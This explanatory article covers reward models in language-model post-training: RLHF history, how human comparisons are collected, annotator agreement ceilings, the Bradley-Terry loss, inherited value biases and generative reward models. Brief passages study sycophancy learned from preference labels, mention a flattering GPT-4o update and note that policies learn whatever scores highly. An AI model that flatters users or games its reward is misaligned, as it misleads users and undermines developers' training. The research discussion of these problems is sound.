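# Reward models trained on human preferences, and their place beside verifiers and AI judges in post-training

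## What supplies the reward when a language model is trained by reinforcement learning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. In work on language models, the term usually means a model that developers have fitted to human choices. People read two answers to the same request and pick the one they like better, and the reward model learns from thousands of these picks to predict which answer people would choose. Developers then use its scores to train the language model, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became famous as the method behind ChatGPT. Since 2024, developers have increasingly used two other sources of scores alongside reward models, namely programs that check an answer against fixed rules and language models that read an answer and judge it.

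### From predicting text to answering people

A language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it tends to continue a document when someone wanted an answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name and then went on to text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

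The difference between those replies comes from post-training, which is all the training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects good answers to sample requests, written by people or other models, and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. Zhou calls this learning by imitation and contrasts it with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and gets feedback on which were better or worse.

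Imitation gets a model surprisingly far, but it has built-in weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, pointed out that the imitation objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, since both depart from the example text. It also pushes the model to copy the poor examples as well as the good ones. Once the model writes on its own, it can drift into text unlike the examples, where its training guides it less. A demonstration also shows only one acceptable answer, not what a worse one would look like.

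### The loop

Reinforcement learning can do without model answers. What it can't do without is a score.

The RLHF Book introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat. At first the thermostat switches the heater on and off at random. It earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise, and training makes the actions that earned points more frequent. After many rounds, it heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone, without ever having been given that rule. This learned mapping from situations to actions is called a policy.

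In reinforcement learning for language models, the language model is the policy. Training software draws a prompt, and the policy writes one or more complete responses, called rollouts. A scorer gives each rollout a number. The software then adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with new prompts. In practice, training recipes also compare each score with an expected score and usually penalize the policy for moving far from its starting model. A later section explains both steps. In standard RLHF, the score applies to the whole response and doesn't indicate which sentences were good.

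The length of a rollout varies widely by task. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million rollouts from one day of training. The median rollout took two minutes and a single turn for instruction following, and 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering.

No person could read and score all the outputs a language model produces during this training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the same problem with much smaller systems, which needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could practically watch and grade. The score therefore has to come from an automatic scorer. The choice of scorer matters so much because the policy will learn to produce whatever scores highly, whether or not anyone wanted it.

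### One refund, three scorers

In an invented example, a customer who paid $240 for a year's subscription cancels after five months and asks the company's assistant how much she will get back and why. The company refunds unused months, minus a $15 cancellation fee. Her seven unused months at $20 each come to $140, so her refund is $125.

The policy writes two rollouts. The first reads, in full, "Your refund is $125." The second thanks the customer for her business, states the monthly price and the months remaining, shows the multiplication, and gives a refund of $140 because it leaves out the fee.

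A verifier is a program that checks a response by fixed rules. Here, it would find the dollar amount in each reply, compare it with 125, and return 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. It takes little compute and always gives the same response the same score. But it does not check the explanation the customer also asked for, so a reply with the right figure would score 1 even if it insulted her. Training a policy with rewards from a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

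An AI judge is a language model that developers prompt to score or compare responses, without having trained it on human preferences for that purpose. The company might give it a rubric, a list of written criteria. Suppose the rubric awards one point each for stating the right amount, mentioning the fee, showing the steps, and thanking the customer. If the judge applies the rubric correctly, the curt reply gets one point and the friendly wrong one gets two. If the right amount is worth three points instead, the curt reply wins 3 to 2. A judge can assess far more of the reply than the verifier can, but someone has to think of the criteria and weight them sensibly, and the judge can still misread the reply.

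A reward model trained on human preferences needs neither the correct answer nor a rubric. People first compare pairs of replies to many requests, and the developer fits the model to their choices. Given the refund request and a reply, the model then outputs a number, which is higher for replies that people would more probably choose. (The Bradley-Terry formula, described later, links the numbers to that probability.) If the people in its training data liked warm, fully worked replies and seldom checked the arithmetic, the $140 reply will probably score higher. But the model may also have learned something the rubric leaves out, for instance that a bare figure strikes a departing customer as rude.

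These categories overlap a little in practice. For example, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned its judges on preference data, as one would a reward model, but the preferences came from another AI judge that served as the gold standard. The three sources differ in where they get the standard for a good answer: a rule that a program can execute, a language model's reading of its instructions, or a record of what people chose.

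### Why people compare answers

A reward can be built from choices between pairs because people can look at two attempts and say which is better, even when they would struggle to write down what a good one is. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function. A designer can try an approximation, but the robot will then often satisfy it without doing what the designer wanted. Demonstrations don't always help either, since a person cannot easily show a machine with many joints and a very unhuman body how to move.

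Earlier systems had people score behaviour directly, but Christiano and colleagues observed while running their experiments that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. In their tests on simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on numerical scores, even though those scores were the tasks' true rewards and contained no human error. This was probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither approach consistently beat the other.

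Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and pick the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the agent to maximise the model's current scores. In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Across the main experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The researchers estimated that the roughly 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

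### From summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts. Summarization already had an automatic measure of quality, ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, but critics had complained for years that it tracked human judgment poorly. The team had people choose between summaries, fitted a reward model to the choices, and trained a policy against it. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. People also judged summaries optimized against the reward model to be better than those optimized for ROUGE. Some of the improvement came from the trained models writing longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their preference rate against the references by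 about five percentage points.

Summarizing is one task, and an assistant has to handle whatever people type. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe to general requests with a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, went through three stages that became the standard outline of post-training:

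1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its base model GPT-3 on them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. Contractors ranked several of the models' answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings (33,000 prompts).
3. The fine-tuned model wrote new answers, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that the reward model gave them (31,000 prompts, with no human labels).

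Contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They also preferred the largest InstructGPT, 78% of the time, to a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues think one reason is that such collections lean towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. These two tasks made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The researchers also noted that they had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general.

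The models behind all three results are generations old, so these win rates don't show how much RLHF adds to a current system. The general method stayed in use longer. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

### Verifiers move to the centre

For about two years after that, reinforcement learning on a language model mostly meant RLHF. Willison (2025) dates the change to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name in *Tülu 3*, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular with its R1 model. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who by December 2025 was calling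 RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training. Karpathy says that models trained against automatic checks on tasks such as math and code puzzles develop strategies that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps.

Much more computing now goes into this part of training. Lambert shows figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of all compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The exact shares are uncertain because the figures come from an outside firm and the later quarters are estimates, but the shift toward post-training is clear.

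Many requests still have no reference answer to check against. Lambert reports that current training setups rely heavily on language models to grade responses to these requests. Training also still uses human preferences. According to the RLHF Book, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

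## How human comparisons are collected and what they record

A reward model learns from many records of which answers people preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces one from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The record shows only which answer the person preferred, not the reason for the choice.

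What a reward model learns from thousands of human comparisons depends heavily on which answers people compared and what the developer told them to look for.

### Prompts and candidate answers

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. OpenAI took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and filtered out personal details. Few people typed plain instructions into the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write the first batch. Over 96% of the data was in English.

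Nvidia built a more recent dataset, HelpSteer3, from public collections of people's conversations with chatbots. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, sampled prompts across topics, levels of complexity and languages. Annotators then skipped prompts that the guidelines ruled out, including requests for unsafe content or for medical, legal or financial advice, and questions about events after July 2024. A reward model trained only on this dataset would have to extrapolate from other prompts to predict how people judge answers to these.

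Two models from a pool of 17 answered each HelpSteer3 prompt. For InstructGPT, OpenAI mostly used its own fine-tuned models. Lambert explains why developers prefer this in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF Book. Each model has its own writing patterns, and the reward model will later have to score one particular policy, so comparisons between answers from that policy or closely related models are more useful than comparisons between other companies' models. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, so a pair can be worth learning from even if both answers are wrong.

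### Instructions and answer formats

OpenAI's contractors had to infer what the customer who wrote each prompt wanted, and they could guess wrong. If the intent was very unclear, they had to skip the prompt. When a customer asked for something potentially harmful, the instructions for training data put helpfulness first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor following instructions could therefore prefer one answer when labeling training data and the other during evaluation.

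Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators rate each of two answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and only then compare them. They should base the comparison mainly on helpfulness, then on correctness. In one worked example, the question is who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Annotators should prefer an answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong to one that names England but gets both right, because the question was about the winner. If they consider two answers tied, they should slightly prefer the shorter one. They may use a search engine but not a language model.

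Annotators can give their verdict in several forms. In the refund example from the previous section, reply A was curt and correct, while reply B was friendly and forgot the cancellation fee. Suppose there is also a reply C that is both friendly and correct. An annotator who checks the arithmetic might record the following:

| Form of answer | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Choice of two | A beats B |
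| Ranking of several | C, then A, then B |
| Strength of preference | A is slightly better than B |
| Ratings per attribute | A: correctness 3, clarity 4, helpfulness 3. B: correctness 2, clarity 4, helpfulness 2 |
| Written critique | "B shows its steps but leaves out the $15 fee, so the refund is wrong." |

Ranking several answers produces many comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, although the pairs overlap and therefore carry less information than the same number of independent ones. HelpSteer3 records the strength of each preference on a six-level scale with no middle option, and annotators add a reason of 10 to 50 words. Developers often discard some of this detail. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced it to a win or loss to train the reward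 model.

Lambert estimates that even a smaller contract with a vendor for comparison data costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. He expects the buyer to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still settling the instructions.

### Specialists, volunteers and machines

HelpSteer3 contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. The vendors required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart. They report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, a measure of agreement beyond chance that counts big disagreements more heavily. That is very high, but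 they calculated it after the filtering had removed much of the disagreement.

The choice of vendor may also have affected the judgments. Scale AI's annotators, who handled general, science and code questions, usually declared one answer clearly better. Annotators from another company, Translated, handled the multilingual questions, and their verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

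The website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects comparisons from its visitors. A visitor enters a request, receives two answers, usually from different models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Visitors judge answers to their own questions, which paid annotators rarely do. But they may simply pick the answer they like, as Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. These researchers used up to 50,000 Arena examples in a study of flattery described below.

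By far the largest of these collections reuses old data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Annotators first checked a small set by hand. They had to look up facts and have code run, and they could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The researchers trained a reward model, found human-checked pairs that it got wrong, and searched the pool for similar pairs. Language models labelled those, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. No people checked the remaining millions. Pairs whose existing label matched the reward model's prediction kept that label, and language models relabelled the others.

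Human effort made a large difference, at least in the first round, where Liu and colleagues tested each ingredient separately. Filtering the extra data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a starting score of 71.0 by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had guidelines for each pair, and 3.2 when they had search engines and other tools as well. Several of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, so part of that gain probably comes from annotators catching errors and is weak evidence of how well the labels capture taste. In an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model.

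### Feedback from ordinary use

Chatbot users also react to answers without being asked. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used people's next messages as labels for the previous answers. They took the messages from WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations.

In a sample of 10,000 messages, about 82% were neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. The researchers had a language model sort the messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. They discarded those that remained neutral, which left 186,000 labelled answers. To find more positive cases, they counted a relevant follow-up question as a sign of engagement. That is a reasonable guess, but people also ask follow-up questions when an answer confuses them. Users who give up and close the window leave no label.

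Users often complained when a model rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model find these cases and corrected 572 labels, a tiny share of the data. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases, compared with 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right choice, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

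On standard tests, the reward models did about as well as those trained on paid comparisons. They were less affected by superficial style, but somewhat worse than the best models at predicting human preferences. For the same amount of data, drawing on ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model. Peng and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best and worst answers from sets of eight new ones, then trained a Llama model on those pairs. The Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark meant to approximate human ratings, rose from 55.7 to 63.5, compared with 57.7 when an older reward model picked the pairs. They didn't try full reinforcement learning, which is far more likely to exploit a reward model's mistakes, and they used only English and Chinese conversations.

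### What 73% agreement implies

Two people often disagree about which answer is better. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. Another group, who had produced none of that data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

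The agreement rate implies a ceiling on how often a reward model can match an annotator's choices. Suppose that every pair has one answer that people in general prefer, and that each annotator picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to the agreement rate of 0.73 gives a p of about 0.84. A perfect reward model would always choose the generally preferred answer, so it would match any one annotator only about 84% of the time.

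InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. This is about as often as the contractors agreed with one another. What counts as good accuracy depends on how often annotators agree, so 80% may be near the best possible on one dataset and poor on another where annotators hardly ever disagree.

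The 84% ceiling is too high if some pairs are harder than others. If everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and the other 54% are pure toss-ups, annotators agree on all the easy pairs and half the toss-ups, which again comes to 73%. The best possible reward model would also reach only 73%, because it can't predict the toss-ups better than chance. With a less extreme mixture, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%.

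Annotators also share mistakes. If two people both trust a fluent but false answer, they agree, and the formula counts their agreement as evidence that they chose well. A reward model that learns the same weakness will match their labels more often and so appear more accurate.

The assumption fails worst when people want different things. Suppose 84% of a company's customers always prefer a brief reply, 16% always prefer a full explanation, and nobody ever makes a mistake. Two customers picked at random will again agree 73% of the time. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether annotators are careless or a minority has different tastes. The two cases need opposite treatment, because collecting more votes per pair averages out careless errors but also hides the minority's preference.

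### Sycophancy in the labels

Many people like to hear that they are right. If that affects which response they choose, a reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and a policy trained against it may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when it is false.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied which features of an answer predict human preferences in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then weighted each feature by how well it predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward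 model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer people preferred, though not always the strongest. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

But an answer that agrees with the user is often correct. Sharma and colleagues did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta did. They had a language model judge whether each user claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human judgments about 92% of the time. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which the less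 agreeable answer won from the share in which the more agreeable answer won. The third dataset, Community Alignment, comes from annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say people generally reward flattery and so teach it to models. The HH-RLHF figures support this conclusion, since agreeing with the user gave a larger advantage when the user was right. The Arena figures fit it less well. When Arena users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more validating answer won far more often than it lost. These are also raw differences, which don't control for length or truthfulness as the earlier regression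 did. Together, the two studies suggest that voters do favour agreement, but that how much they favour it depends on who they are and what instructions they are given. Even examples of agreeing with a user who is right can contribute to flattery, because a reward model trained mostly on such examples may learn to reward agreement itself.

Lambert lists other habits that affect the labels, such as judging an answer by its opening words or favouring length and neat formatting. A later section covers what happens when training amplifies these biases, including the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

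### One score for people with different tastes

Suppose the company whose customers split 84 to 16 asks them to rate replies out of ten. The majority slightly prefer a brief reply, giving it 7 and a full explanation 6. The minority can't use a brief reply, so they give it 1 and the full explanation 9. The average rating is 6.04 for brief replies and 6.48 for full ones, but brief replies win pairwise votes 84 to 16. A reward model fitted to those votes scores brief replies higher, and the policy learns to be brief with everyone.

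The votes don't record how much people cared or who they were. If the assistant could tell the two kinds of customer apart and give each the reply they like, the average rating would be 7.32.

Asking for strength of preference recovers some of the first loss, provided the developer uses these ratings in training and annotators use the scale in the same way. The two groups of HelpSteer3 annotators may well have used it differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators and checking before training for which kinds of claim the data rewards agreement. This can correct a skewed sample, but if the 84 to 16 split is already accurate, training will still favor the majority's preference. A developer could also keep the pairs on which people disagree and train a model to predict how the votes would split. HelpSteer3 is poorly suited to studying differences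 in taste because it drops the most contested pairs, partly because such tasks may be too subjective.

The remedy that best fits the example is to tell the model something about the person it is answering. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the request, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. They tested finished assistants, not reward models that take a profile as input, but the same problem could easily arise with those reward models. A profile is useful when it records that a customer likes full explanations, but it makes flattering her easier if it also records which of her opinions she would like to hear confirmed.

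## How comparisons are turned into a reward model

Most reward models are language models with one layer replaced. As a language model reads a text, it represents what it has read so far as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA 7B, the list has 4,096 entries. The model's output layer turns this list into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a scalar reward model, the developer replaces the output layer with one that multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. In the usual version, the model reads the prompt and a complete response, and the new layer converts the hidden state at the last token into a single number, the score. Lambert shows the code for this version in *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF.

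Training adjusts the new layer and the rest of the network. The training data contain people's choices between responses rather than correct scores, so the developer needs a formula that links the scores of two responses to the chance that people will choose one over the other.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard formula is one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item with strength 3 would beat an item with strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so developers define an item's strength as e raised to the power of its score r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by A's strength then leaves only the difference between the scores:

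P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

Training looks for the parameters that make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. That means multiplying the probabilities of all the choices together, which would give an unmanageably small number. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns it into a quantity to minimize, called the loss. For a single comparison:

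loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Take the refund replies from earlier, where A was curt but correct and B was friendly but left out the fee. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.8 and B at 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 0.7685. The loss is −log 0.7685, about 0.26, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.2315, about 1.46, if the annotator chose B.

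Each comparison moves the two scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. Here, a vote for A widens the gap in proportion to 0.23, and a vote for B narrows it in proportion to 0.77. These changes cancel out when about 77 in 100 annotators choose A, so the gap after training reflects how often people prefer one response, not how much better they think it is. For the company whose customers split 84 to 16 over brief replies, the gap would be log(84/16), about 1.66.

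When everyone chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, however wide it already is. A reward model trained repeatedly on the same pairs can therefore reduce its loss by memorizing them and pushing their scores further apart. Lambert notes that developers usually train for only one pass through the data to avoid this overfitting.

### What the score means

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 11.8 and 10.6, and the predicted probability is still 0.77. As Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey of RLHF, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. The zero point is arbitrary, so a negative score doesn't mean that a response is bad, and two terrible responses can score 1.8 and 0.6 just as easily as two excellent ones.

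The data also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate, because people only compared responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every refund reply but not to the score of any poem would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. In practice, one network scores both, so it will produce some relation between their scores, but that relation isn't based on direct comparisons between refund replies and poems.

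This matters when a developer wants to keep only the best responses for further training. In Lambert's example, five prompts each have four scored responses. Keeping the top response to each prompt covers all five prompts, but keeping the five highest scores overall gives two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Selecting by overall score can favor easy prompts. For the same reason, a company that wants to send customers any reply scoring above 1 must first check what a score of 1 corresponds to.

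The formula also puts all responses to a prompt in a single order. If people choose A over B 77% of the time, and B over a fourth reply, D, 77% of the time, the two score gaps of 1.2 add up to 2.4. The model then has to predict that people choose A over D 92% of the time. If people are evenly split between A and D, perhaps because different qualities stand out in different pairs, no set of scores can fit all three results. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation.

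### Rankings, preference strength and separate attributes

Annotators often record more than a choice between two responses, and developers have adapted the loss to use the extra information. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues split each contractor's ranking into pairs, kept all the pairs for a prompt in the same training batch, and averaged their losses. A prompt with 36 pairs therefore counted the same as one with six.

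The Plackett-Luce model treats a whole ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Suppose reply C, which is both friendly and correct, scores 2.5. The probability that an annotator puts C first is about 0.61. The probability of then choosing A over B is 0.77 as before, so the ranking C, A, B has a probability of about 0.47. With only two responses, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. The developers of the open model Starling used Plackett-Luce.

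For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap before calculating the loss, using larger margins for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give a margin of 3. With a margin of 1, the refund replies' gap of 1.2 would count as 0.2, and the loss would rise from 0.26 to 0.60. Training would therefore push their scores further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the training data grew.

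If annotators rate attributes such as correctness, clarity and helpfulness separately, the new layer can output one number for each. The developer fits these numbers directly to the ratings, without the Bradley-Terry formula. A predicted correctness of 2 out of 5 can then be interpreted without comparing it to another response's score, but only to the extent that annotators use the scale the same way. Training a policy requires a single number, so the developer also has to decide how to weight the attributes.

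Researchers also train reward models on labels marking responses as correct or incorrect. Lambert distinguishes these outcome reward models from reward models trained on preferences. An outcome reward model learns from individual labelled responses instead of pairs, and it estimates the probability of correctness at every token. Process reward models learn from labels marking each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. Confusingly, some papers use "outcome reward model" for a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, though that model still outputs a single score with an arbitrary zero point.

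### What a reward model inherits

A scalar reward model is a language model with a new last layer. The language model has already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains, and it affects both the reward model's accuracy and which answers the reward model favors.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that a better starting model could improve performance by up to 14% over the most common choice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models built from several versions of Llama 8B and trained on the same preference data. Every version that had already gone through some post-training made a better reward model than the base version, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version made the best. Specific skills gained in post-training also appeared to carry over to the reward model.

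*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked for inherited values in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists have lists of words that relate to agency (personal goals, as in "success" or "skills") and to communion (relationships, as in "love" or "friends"). Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed for 27 versions about the worst thing ever.

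The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical convention. On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models were communion words and none were agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training, including in versions that had only been pretrained.

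Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings. They repeated the word test after every 1,000 training steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Even then, both models still differed from one built on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma model.

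HelpSteer3 has 40,476 comparisons, well below the 100,000 threshold. But the trained models had only two or three billion parameters, and the threshold could be different for larger ones. The test also used one-word answers to odd questions. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, still far shorter than a normal reply. The experiments are good evidence that preference data don't fully overwrite what the starting model learned, but they provide little evidence of how different two trained assistants would be as a result.

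The researchers also tested reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and found a large gap between the Llama and Gemma versions. That group had kept the original output layer and added a loss term that preserved the model's ability to write text. These choices may also have preserved the starting model's biases, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

### Reward models that write before they judge

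A generative reward model keeps the output layer and uses it to write a judgment. Given a request and two responses, it typically describes the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives a verdict. An AI judge can do this from its instructions alone, but developers train a generative reward model to match human choices.

Reward models that write out their judgments are often trained with reinforcement learning. The model writes several judgments of the same pair, a program compares each verdict with the human label, and training raises the probability of the judgments whose verdicts match. During training, the reward model is therefore a policy, and its reward comes from a verifier that treats human preferences as the correct answers.

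Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) documents a full example. Nemotron 3 Nano is an open language model that has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them for each token. After supervised fine-tuning and RLVR, Nvidia trained it against a generative reward model built on Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. Nvidia trained the reward model on HelpSteer3, a selection of votes from Arena and a set of synthetic safety examples. It showed the reward model each pair of responses in both orders, so that the model would not learn to favor whichever came first.

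The reward model gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first response is far better and 6 that the second is. Its reward during training was:

R = −10 × (1 if the format is wrong, otherwise 0) − (error in the first helpfulness score) − (error in the second) − (error in the ranking)

Suppose annotators gave the curt refund reply a helpfulness of 3, the friendly one a 2, and the pair a ranking of 3, meaning the curt reply is slightly better. A judgment with scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2 is off by one on the first score and by one on the ranking, so its reward is −2. A perfect judgment gets 0. A judgment with scores of 2 and 3 and a ranking of 4 picks the wrong reply and gets −3, only slightly worse than the judgment that picked the right reply but exaggerated its lead. Unlike a simple check of the verdict, this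 reward gives partial credit for near misses.

### From pairwise verdicts to one number per rollout

Nemotron 3 Nano generated 16 rollouts for each prompt, and each rollout needed a single score. Nvidia arranged the rollouts in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16 judgments per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each rollout appears in two comparisons, once as the first response and once as the second, and its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

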